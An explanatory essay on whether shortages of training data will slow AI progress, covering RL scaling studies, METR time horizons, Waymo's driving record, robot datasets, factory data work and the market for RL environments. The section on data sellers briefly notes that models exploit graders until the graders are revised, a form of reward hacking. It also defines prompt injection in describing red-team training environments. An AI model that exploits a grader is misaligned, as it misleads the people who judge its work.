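Qin and colleagues give a formula for telling when extra computing power can make up for missing data. It distinguishes cases where performance is limited mainly by computing power, data, or model size, and it converts reused or derived text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. Because the benefit of reusing text levels off, a developer with a small set of medical records could run short of useful data long before it ran out of computing power.

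RL on maths is a clear example of inefficient learning. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. These 1.6 million-plus attempts, far more than any student makes, raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 14% to 33%.

The returns also diminish. According to the curves Cheng and colleagues fitted to their results, each doubling of maths training adds about five points on AIME 2024, four on the planning test and one on LiveCodeBench. If the curve continued, raising the LiveCodeBench score by another five points through maths alone would take about 20 times as much training. They found that such curves predicted later results well in some cases and poorly in others, so the estimate is rough, but it shows why a developer would usually collect programming problems instead.

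These experiments also allow a small test of Reed's claim that past efficiency gains came mostly from better data, since they can change the data while keeping the algorithms fixed, or the reverse. The claim is hard to check from the history of AI because developers often changed both together. If a new model needs half as much computing power to reach an old score, either change could be responsible.

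Cheng and colleagues kept the algorithm the same and added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 maths problems. This raised the score after training from 33% to 46% on AIME 2024, a maths test, and from 24% to 30% on CodeContests, a programming test. The score on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, rose by only about one point. Hu and colleagues instead compared two RL algorithms. Training on maths improved maths scores by 3.1 points with the standard GRPO and by 4.0 points with the newer DAPO. The change of data had the larger effect, which fits Reed's claim and the research by Ho and Millidge that he cites for it. But the two experiments used different models, and DAPO is closely related to GRPO, so the results don't show how much a new kind of algorithm would help.

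### How far other fields trail software

The research organisation METR compares AI models across fields by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing tests. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, maths and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for work on a computer screen, such as clicking through websites and applications, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

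These horizons are now out of date, but the growth rates can still be used to estimate how many years one field lags another. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use would take just under two years to reach the level software had already reached. If both fields kept growing at that rate, computer use would stay that far behind. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The table shows how long a lagging field would need to reach the leader's present level.

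| Gap | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1.9 years | 9.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 4.4 years | 22.1 years |

Even very large gaps close within five years if most fields improve as fast as software, but the same gaps take decades to close if many fields improve as slowly as self-driving did. The rate of improvement in lagging fields therefore matters more than how far behind they are now.

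METR had too little evidence to say whether fields with such short horizons tend to catch up or stagnate, because computer use was the only one it examined. The gap may also have had little to do with training data, since 75% of failures on one computer-use test were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. And METR used tests that are cheap to run and score, which are the easiest for developers to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in them.

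### Ratings by people who do the work

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and human work, covered 44 occupations. A later study from MIT FutureTech, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covered many more. The researchers gave 41 AI models 12,078 examples of 6,648 work tasks from the O*NET database. People with experience of the work rated the answers, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total. They judged 60% of the answers usable without editing, and 27% better than an average worker's.

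The study's title contrasts two ways AI might improve. In a crashing wave, models nearly always fail at tasks beyond a certain length until a new model suddenly succeeds at them. In a rising tide, success rates rise together for short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points, and newer models improved by similar amounts at every length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

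Fields with little public data did not lag in this study. Computing and mathematical occupations, which have more records of actual work online than almost any others, had a success rate of 55.6%. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest rate, 69.0%, and legal occupations had the lowest, 49.8%. The computing tasks were longer, averaging 20 hours against five, but by the study's overall estimate this explains only about three or four points of the 13-point gap between computing and repair.

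The study's design probably explains more. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks where a language model could save time, put all the necessary information in the question, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Writing a repair report is very different from finding the fault in a boiler. Because the questions included everything the model needed to know about a workplace, the test cannot show whether the model would have known it otherwise. The study is good evidence that models can do much of the written work in many occupations, but weak evidence that they can learn whole occupations without further data.

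Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, so the lagging occupations were not clearly catching up. At least for written work, this doesn't fit Hugh-Jones's prediction that AI will master one field after another. But laboratories may have produced the broad improvement by buying data for many fields at once.

The study measured the same improvement in two ways. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Success depended so little on task length that a slight rise in the success rate let models match their old performance on much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues prefer the failure rate for this reason. In a field where success depends so little on length, a short doubling time doesn't mean that AI is about to take over the work.

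### Code that passes tests but not review

Reed's example of solutions that satisfy an automatic grader but not the people who maintain the software matches a result from METR (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR found that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they saw, all of which the projects had already accepted. After the adjustment, the automatic scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers'.

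Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also be too strict, because some check for one particular solution. METR looked for this error and found it in only one of 27 problems, so the tests in its sample were mostly too lenient.

The finding supports Reed's point about unreliable tests, but it doesn't show that the missing skills are hard for models to learn. The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on ability. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which improved on Anthropic's previous model mainly in the quality of its code. Open-source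 projects also publish many of their reviews, so developers can collect examples of what maintainers want. Few other professions have such a public record of how experts judge each other's work.

METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. When METR counts only the models that were the best at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a margin of error several times that size. A real difference would be evidence against the rapid view, because it would mean that test results increasingly overstate what AI can do. METR suspects that tests of office work, such as a version of GDPval, overstate usefulness in a similar way.

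### Whether AI research has enough data

Davidson's explosion begins with AI research, so a shortage of data there would delay everything that follows. But much of the daily work in AI research is programming, for which data is plentiful. METR's main measurements of time horizons come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are among the fields where models do best.

AI systems already do some of the routine analysis in published research. For example, Cheng and colleagues had one language model label the strategy in each of 7,680 answers and another check the labels. People decided what counted as a strategy and wrote the instructions. This shows that AI can take over a tedious, well-specified part of a study, but not that it could have chosen the research question.

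METR compares the work its time horizons measure to that of a new employee or outside contractor, who lacks the background knowledge of someone with years in the job. Researchers leave much of this knowledge unwritten. METR also notes that the date of full automation of AI research will depend on the last skills AI learns, so strong performance in programming may be little help in predicting it.

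Choosing a good research project is likely to be one of those last skills, because each example takes so long to produce. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each finish six projects a year would get 6,000 examples a year of a decision and its result, if it recorded them all. The smallest training set that Wu and colleagues used was larger, at about 10,000 problems, and their models could attempt each problem many times. A laboratory can't repeat a two-month project thousands of times to see which decisions lead to success. It could run many smaller experiments instead, and AI researchers would run far more of them than people can, but these would help models learn to judge large projects only to the extent that small experiments predict the results of large ones.

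## What happened in driving, robotics and factories

Developers of self-driving cars, robots and factory software have spent years collecting data that wasn't available online. Slow learning caused some of their delays, but others came from proving that a car is safe or persuading a factory to share its files, which a better learning algorithm would speed up much less.

### Why self-driving took decades

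In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Both improved through a feedback loop: a better system could practise in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next version. AlphaZero did this in a few hours by playing against itself, while the cars took more than two decades. They argue that the cars took longer because safety limits how much each round of driving can expand on the one before.

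As an invented example, suppose a company starts with one car and doubles its fleet whenever it is satisfied with the results. After 12 doublings it has 4,096 cars, close to the 4,488 that the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) reports for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. This takes three years if each doubling takes three months, and 12 years if each takes a year. A game-playing program can run thousands of copies on the first day, because nobody is hurt when it loses.

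Some problems also appear only at a certain scale. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reports that Waymo's cars once honked at each other in the middle of the night because so many had crowded into the lot where they waited for passengers.

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and from the beginning it wanted the cars to drive on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Passengers could not take driverless freeway rides until November 2025, 16 years later. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told reporters that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

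Waymo's service grew quickly once its cars worked on city streets. Oh, in *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, reports 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and ten times that by the spring of 2026, doubling about every six or seven months. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the service covered 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. Waymo therefore took well over a decade to reach the first areas and about two years to reach most of the others.

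### Twenty hours of practice against 271 million miles

A teenager learns to drive with roughly 20 hours of practice, or about 500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is about 540,000 times the teenager's practice. Waymo's total leaves out test drives with a human driver and simulated driving, which had already reached billions of miles by 2019.

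The ratio exaggerates how much data the cars needed to drive, because they drove most of those miles after they could already carry passengers, including about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The teenager also starts with 16 years of experience of seeing and moving, and is still a poor driver after 20 hours. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer that cause serious injury or death. These are the company's own comparisons, but they suggest that the extra miles made the cars much better drivers than a teenager.

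Unusual situations better show how inefficiently the cars learn. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had been driving into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and restarted the service in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in every other market.

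Potter says the June recall covered more than a dozen such incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* dates them to April and May, when Waymo's fleet was driving about 3.9 million miles a week by FutureSearch's count. That is roughly one reported incident for every two or three million miles, on all kinds of road. Waymo equates 270 million miles with 300 human lifetimes of driving, so one person would take about three lifetimes to drive two or three million miles.

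The fleet can therefore find rare mistakes much faster than any person. But people seldom need to make this mistake to avoid it. A new driver who has never seen a closed freeway lane understands what a row of cones and a crew in bright jackets mean. Waymo's engineers had the May incidents to learn from, a fleet of thousands and several months, but their fix still did not work everywhere.

Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software because they had passed buses with flashing lights. Federal investigators are looking into whether the update failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the remedy. Reed expects similar repeated attempts in most fields, each revealing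 what the last one missed.

### How long it takes to prove that a car is safe

A company can know how to make a car drive well long before it can prove that the car is safe. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of accident r times per mile on average. A car that was no better would have a probability of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without one, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r.

El Español reports 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, so a car that had none would need to drive about 800,000 miles to show that it was safer. Deaths are much rarer, at very roughly one per 100 million miles on American roads, so showing that a car causes fewer of them would take about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars now drive that far in a year and a half. In May 2024, when Waymo gave a tenth as many rides, it would have taken about 15 years, assuming mileage was proportional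 to rides.

An AI that learned to drive in 20 hours would need just as many miles to prove it was safe, and a large change to its software might restart the count. Regulators could accept less evidence, as they do when they license a teenager after a short test. They can do this for people because they have a century of evidence about how new drivers behave.

Getting permission can take longer than either learning or proof. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides in months, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026), but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In Houston the company began with riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. This is encouraging for the rapid view because a car that had learned to drive in Phoenix did not need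 another 15 years to learn Houston, which answers a version of Hugh-Jones's question about the town planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol.

The freeway ban is harder to classify because a regulator imposed it, but the cars also lacked a skill that the regulator had good reason to require. Waymo points out that the incidents on US Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and a more permissive state might have let the rides continue because of the overall crash record. How soon the cars meet California's standard depends on both how high the standard is and how fast they learn.

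### Whether other work resembles driving

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same loop will slow AI in many fields. They accept that booking travel or serving customers is much less dangerous than driving, but say mistakes are still serious enough to make it hard to learn from real experience. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so they expect the loop to run separately in each sector and, for complex tasks, perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and reluctance to share records would further limit how much an AI could learn in many places at once.

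Their point about danger applies less to work that someone can check before it has any effect. An accountant can throw out a bad forecast, and the corrected version becomes training data. If checking the AI's work takes less time than doing it, developers can collect experience in a thousand offices at once without first proving that the AI is reliable. They can't do this with driving, because a passenger can't review a turn before the car makes it. Surgery, power stations and air traffic control have the same problem, as does any decision whose bad effects appear too late to correct.

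Second Thoughts suggests how a defender of fast timelines might reply. An AI that becomes superhuman at programming in the laboratory might acquire general skills that let it learn other work with little feedback. Adventurous start-ups or lightly regulated countries might also adopt AI early and force more cautious competitors to follow. Waymo's growth since 2024 shows how fast a system can spread once it works, but the company reached that point by being cautious, and its freeway service stopped when the cars did not perform well enough.

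### Where robots get their data

Robot developers have to produce most of their own data. Developers of language models could start with text people had already written, but nobody had kept comparable records of how much force it takes to open a jar or what a hand does when a plate begins to slip.

The traditional method of collecting robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance while software records its movements and what its cameras see. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) calls this costly and labour-intensive, and says the recordings often cover only a narrow range of places and tasks. A newer method gives people a handheld gripper fitted with sensors, which they can use in an ordinary kitchen or workshop without a robot. Developers also train on video filmed from a person's point of view and on extra examples they generate in simulation.

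Robotics datasets have become large by the standards of the field. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. But robotics still has far less training data than language. The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the difference a "100,000-year data gap". Van der Hoeven's *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* explains this as the time a person would need to read the text used to train large language models.

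The table converts these amounts into hours, assuming Goldberg's reader never stops, Waymo's cars average 25 miles an hour, and an 18-year-old has been awake 16 hours a day since birth.

| Experience | Hours | Length if played without a break |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager's driving practice | 20 | under a day |
| Xiaomi's robot data | over 100,000 | over 11 years |
| An 18-year-old's waking life | 105,000 | 12 years |
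| Waymo's driverless miles | 10.9 million | 1,240 years |
| Reading a language model's training text | 877 million | 100,000 years |

Xiaomi would need nearly 9,000 times as much data to reach the amount in the last row of the table. A thousand people each recording for 2,000 hours a year would take more than 400 years to produce it, while 100,000 people could do it in a little over four. That would be an enormous workforce, but a possible one for an industry that expected to sell millions of robots.

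Robots probably don't need to reach that figure. An hour of reading isn't directly comparable to an hour of washing dishes, and nobody has shown that a household robot needs as many hours as a chatbot. Xiaomi's collection already has about as many hours as an 18-year-old has spent awake, and most 18-year-olds can cook a simple meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison overstates the value of the robot's data, because 18-year-olds also learned by touching things and seeing what happened, which they couldn't do by watching someone else's hand. It still suggests that robots lack both enough data and an efficient way to learn from it.

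### Whether more robot data closes the gap

More data helps, but recordings from new places help more than additional recordings from the same place. A review, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that robot recordings are so similar to each other that much of a collection is effectively repeated data. In one experiment it describes, people recorded single tasks with handheld grippers, and developers tested the trained robot in new places with new objects. The robot's success rate kept rising as the training data covered more places and objects, but adding demonstrations of the same kind soon stopped helping. *Teach and Grow* (2026) also reports that varied data often helps more than repeated data.

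This makes the hours in the table a poor guide to progress. A robot may learn less from a thousand hours in one kitchen than from one hour in each of a thousand kitchens, but the second approach requires permission from a thousand families. In Davidson's terms, the shortage is of data coverage, and the difficulty of getting access to homes and workplaces affects robotics much as it affects office work.

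Video of people may be a cheaper source of variety. *UniWAM* (2026) trained a model on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of first-person human video. The human video helped only once the collection reached 1,000 hours, and then helped more as the collection grew. With less data, the visual and physical differences between people and robots seem to have interfered. The model also had to learn physical descriptions that applied to both; otherwise, it represented human and robot movements largely separately. If the trend continues, developers could replace some robot recordings with existing video, but they would first need a substantial collection of robot data.

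*WorldToken* (2026) trained models of five sizes on simulated tasks, with more ambiguous results. When the amount of data increased 58-fold, the success rate rose by 33 to 39 percentage points and errors in predicting the correct movements fell by about half. If errors follow a power law, as they seemed to in this experiment, halving them again would take roughly 30 to 85 times as much data.

Larger models also predicted the movements better, but did not improve as much at the tasks. *WorldToken* suggests that the data may lack variety, because the simulator creates new examples by altering a fixed set of human demonstrations. This supports the sceptics' complaint that synthetic data is circular, at least for this kind of simulator. A simulator with more original situations might work better, but somebody would have to know which situations to include.

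Roboticists disagree about how to close the data gap. The Robot Report describes a dispute between those who want to collect more data and those who prefer conventional engineering, in which people program much of the robot's behaviour directly. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) favours engineering. The two approaches could work together. A robot that relies partly on hand-written rules can earn money in a warehouse while recording its work, and Waymo's cars have done something similar on the road.

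*Teach and Grow* points out that the known scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot goes to work. They don't describe a robot that learns a skill on the job, keeps it and uses it to learn the next one faster. This possibility matters most to the rapid view because, if such a robot existed, the size of its first training set would matter much less.

### What it takes to get data out of a factory

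Factories already produce far more data than they use. Sarah Constantin, who worked for the software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, described in 2024 why this data is so hard to turn into something an AI can learn from. Palantir built databases and analysis tools, but she thinks its unusual strength was its willingness to send large numbers of staff to its customers. At least a third of its employees did this kind of work. They had to get through four stages:

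1. **Obtain the data.** Departments guard their records for reasons of security, rivalry or fear for their jobs. Constantin says it could be easier to sell a company software for several million dollars than to get the data needed to deliver it. One company made potential suppliers spend more than a million dollars on a secure room before it would agree to a sale.
2. **Digitise it.** She heard of a large aerospace manufacturer that kept the results of aircraft quality tests as scans of handwritten forms. Other data sits inside individual machines on the factory floor, where even the team running the next machine may be unable to see it.
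3. **Clean it.** Somebody has to put the records into a consistent format and work out what they mean. Two identical columns might be copies of one sensor's output or the readings of two sensors that happened to agree during that run. The data alone can't settle which, so the engineer has to ask someone who knows the machine.
4. **Store and serve it.** The company then needs computers and software that let people search the combined data and keep it up to date.

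She argues that the work of obtaining and cleaning data grows roughly in proportion to the number of sources, because each has a different owner and its own quirks. She also says that setting up other large business software, such as Salesforce, can take a year or more, even with help from specialist firms. She therefore concludes that AI will spread through industry only as fast as people can negotiate and learn, as computers did, though she expects the eventual returns to be very high.

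Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of what can go wrong at the cleaning stage. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The records were complete and digital, but the developers had not accounted for when and why someone made each entry.

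Even clean data and a working system may not change a factory quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electrification, where productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying he doesn't expect self-improving AI to be an exception to such patterns.

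### Cleaning the data with AI, or going round the factory

Readers with similar jobs largely confirmed Constantin's description. One had worked at a hedge fund where staff spent much of their time cleaning numerical data, even though the fund bought it already standardised from a specialist supplier. But several readers thought she had underestimated how much AI would change the work.

One reply was that AI could do most of the cleaning itself. A reader in the software industry thought this would save thousands of hours per company, and expected connections for sharing core business data to be widespread within a few years at most. When Constantin tried commercial chatbots in 2024, she found it quicker to reformat files with her own scripts. Her experience is now a weak guide because AI has since become much better at programming, which is a large part of this job, though it hasn't improved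 as much at persuading a suspicious department head.

How much time that would save depends on how much of the work is negotiating for data and how much is cleaning it. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory has 100 sources of data, and each takes 40 hours to negotiate for and 60 hours to clean, or 10,000 hours in all. An AI that did 95% of the cleaning would reduce the total to 4,300 hours. Further improvement in cleaning could save at most another 300 hours, because the remaining 4,000 would be negotiation.

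Another reader argued that if a company would gain a great deal by hiring thousands of good workers, it should gain as much by giving AI agents the same access to its files. Someone else replied that banks and other regulated firms grant access one project at a time and require a person to sign for it. A manager might reasonably hesitate to sign for an AI, because the damage it could do is less familiar, and may be greater, than the damage one careless employee can do.

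The most radical reply was that very capable AI could bypass existing companies by learning from published research, building its own prediction tools from public data and running experiments with robots. Constantin conceded that an AI that could run its own experiments would potentially be "the whole game". She expected this within a few years for easily automated work, such as moving liquids between tubes and photographing the results, but thought the full range of a chemist's bench work would take much longer.

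Bypassing existing factories in this way would therefore still require robot data, which is in short supply. A new chip-maker run by AI would also lack the unpublished knowledge that established ones have accumulated, and would have to repeat many of their mistakes. But it could record everything in a usable form from the first day, which would be a real advantage. A reader at a clinical research company said that when trial staff insist on their own wording in a form, instead of the standard terms, they can add thousands of hours of data cleaning at the end.

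### How much time a better learner would save

People working on driving, robotics and factories all found that the most useful data came from places they had not yet worked in. Those who expect a fast takeoff can accept this, because the systems in all these cases learned far less efficiently than people do, and Davidson's argument is about what happens once AI learns at least as efficiently as people. Learning that efficiently would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

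The ability to learn like a person would probably have helped most in robotics. A robot with that ability might manage with datasets of about the present size, especially if they covered more homes and workplaces and included touch.

In driving, an efficient learner would have understood closed lanes after a few examples, saving Waymo several rounds of fixes. It might have reached freeways years earlier. It would still have needed a long record without serious accidents, unless regulators accepted a short test, and a smaller fleet would have taken longer to build that record.

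Factories are the hardest case for this answer because people were doing the learning there. Palantir's staff had ordinary human sample efficiency, yet obtaining and cleaning the data still took them a great deal of labour. But much of that labour went into making tidy tables for statistical software that couldn't use data in any other form. A newly hired process engineer can learn without a unified database by reading the handwritten forms, watching the machines and asking the operators what the strange readings mean. An AI that could learn in the same way would avoid most of the cleaning, though the company would first have to give it access to the factory.

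## What AI companies buy and what other companies will share

An AI lab that cannot get access to a company's files can hire people who used to work there. OpenAI has done this with investment bankers in a secretive programme called Project Mercury, El Chmouri reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (2025). More than 100 former bankers from firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and KKR were building financial models in Excel for $150 an hour. OpenAI said that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts.

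Applicants spend about 20 minutes answering a chatbot's questions, then take a test on financial statements and another on building financial models. Those who pass hand in one model a week. They write a request in simple terms, build the workbook that answers it, and correct it after a reviewer comments. They must also follow the industry's formatting conventions, including margin sizes and percentages in italics.

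At this pace, 100 people produce about 5,000 workbooks a year. If each workbook takes 20 hours, which is only a guess, it would cost $3,000, and the year's output would cost $15 million. That output would take about 50 person-years of work, compared with 330 person-years per job in Davidson's imagined recordings. El Chmouri describes the bankers submitting finished workbooks, not recordings of how they made them. The collection may therefore still lack the intermediate steps, which are Davidson's example of missing coverage.

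Former staff can bring their skills but not their old employer's confidential deal files, so hiring them works best for skills that many people have and can practise away from the office.

### What a task costs

Laboratories buy both RL environments and the individual tasks, each with its grader, that run in them. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, where it must calculate companies' growth rates. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. Usually engineers build the software, while doctors, lawyers or accountants devise the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score them, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. (This is Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

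Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack. The laboratory also pays for the computing power its model uses while practising. The table gives an estimated cost of teaching a model one office program with 300 tasks, assuming a mid-range price of $1,000 per task.

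| Item | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the program | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 300 tasks with graders | $1,000 each | $300,000 |
| Computing power for practice | $2,400 per task | $720,000 |
| Total | | $1.32 million |

An exclusive deal, which stops the seller from offering the same material to other laboratories, costs four to five times as much. The first two rows would then come to between $2.4 million and $3 million.

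The computing figure comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by Mechanize, which sells environments and has an interest in persuading customers that cheap tasks waste money. Mechanize assumes that an attempt uses about 100,000 tokens at $15 per million, which costs $1.50. It expects attempts to become about five times longer within a year, so each would cost $7.50 and 320 of them would cost $2,400. If a badly written grader rewards the wrong behaviour, the laboratory wastes all 320 attempts.

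Programming tasks can be much cheaper because software can assemble them from public records. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model wrote installation instructions for each change, and a program then ran the tests. The program kept a change only if it fixed every failing test and broke none that had passed. About 5% of the changes passed this filter, leaving 21,336 tasks. Commissioning that many at $1,000 each would have cost $21 million. Bankers have no public archive that pairs each request with its solution and a test.

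### How fast sales have grown

Mercor, one of the largest sellers, took in $250 million in its latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, up from $1 million a year 27 months earlier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave these figures in November 2026, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier, CNA reported in *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

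The research firm Sacra estimates that the annual rate of sales rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later, $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion in October. On these estimates, sales doubled about every three months in 2025 and about every five months in 2026.

Companies and journalists have given figures for several of its competitors.

| Seller | Gross sales | Source |
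|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion a year, October 2026 | NDTV |
| Handshake | over $1 billion a year, early 2026 | Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch |
| Surge | over $1 billion in 2024 | *Feeding the machine* |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year, 2026 | Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch |
| Scale AI | $870 million or over $1.4 billion in 2024 | *Feeding the machine*; Kourabi and Patel |

These are gross figures, meaning what customers pay before the seller pays its experts. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue went to its experts, according to The Information's account of a Mercor financial document, relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models.

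When one seller takes customers from another, its growth overstates the market's growth. Scale AI lost much of its business after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, because other laboratories did not want Meta to learn which data they were ordering. Laboratories also spend money on data without going through a seller. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI is building its own team to recruit experts. Laboratories also use their own computers to generate data, which takes about 20% of their computing power, according to guesses reported by Transformer. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's 2026 computing budget for research and development at about $19 billion. If the 20% figure were true of OpenAI, it would be spending nearly $4 billion a year on computing to generate data.

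### Whether experts are scarce

People who build environments disagree about what limits production. Peter McIntyre blames a shortage of top red teamers. His company needs them for environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a web page or document gives the model malicious instructions. Transformer reports the same shortage of experts in many other fields. But one founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is hard, while finding them isn't very hard.

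Both may be right about different fields. Suppose each specialist can spare five hours a week and each task takes ten hours of specialists' time. That includes writing the task, having a second person solve it without seeing the answer, and reviewing the grader. A field with 5,000 willing specialists could make 10,000 tasks in four weeks, while a field with 50 would need nearly eight years. Higher pay would persuade some of those 50 to work longer hours, but training more specialists would take years.

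Quality control is difficult even with plenty of applicants. Contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work, in which case the laboratory pays for expert judgement and gets another model's output instead. Graders also need many revisions before models stop exploiting them. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that the market is full of buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

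We can't tell from sales figures whether quality has kept up. Mercor's sales quadrupled in ten months, but laboratories may have bought four times as many tasks, paid more for harder ones, or done some of each. The growth does show that a company can organise a lot of expert work quickly. At Project Mercury's rate, two thirds of $3 billion would buy about 13 million hours, or 6,700 person-years. That is as much work as Davidson's recordings would contain for 20 occupations.

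### A hundred billion dollars a year

In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue predicts that AI labs will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. The title refers to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and DePue wants a similarly ambitious project to collect data. He estimates that data sellers' sales now total about $7 billion. This is plausible, since the latest figures for Mercor, Handshake, Surge and Micro1 add up to about $5.5 billion.

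He calls growth of more than tenfold by 2030 quite reasonable. But tenfold growth would take the total only to $70 billion. To reach $100 billion, the market would have to grow 14-fold, almost doubling every year for four years. It has recently grown faster than that, though from a much smaller base.

DePue's main reason is that data and computing power are equally important, so laboratories should invest in them about equally. This doesn't follow from the scaling laws he starts from. Under the Chinchilla rule, a laboratory with four times as much computing power should roughly double both the size of its model and the amount of data. At constant prices, spending on computing would quadruple while spending on data only doubled, so data would take a smaller share of the budget. His argument therefore works only if the price of data rises steeply. He has good reason to expect this, because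 laboratories got most of their earlier data from the internet for little or nothing and must now pay for unpublished material.

Equal spending on data and computing is more plausible for RL, where a task at the top of the usual price range costs nearly as much as the computing power used to train on it. But a lab can reuse the task to train later models, paying only for the computing.

DePue also argues that data that fills the last gaps in a model's knowledge could be worth far more than the data that made the model moderately good, even if it is obscure and expensive. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 82% of the time, so someone still has to check everything. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time, and the employer might stop checking. Data sales could therefore keep growing even if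 models can already do most of each job.

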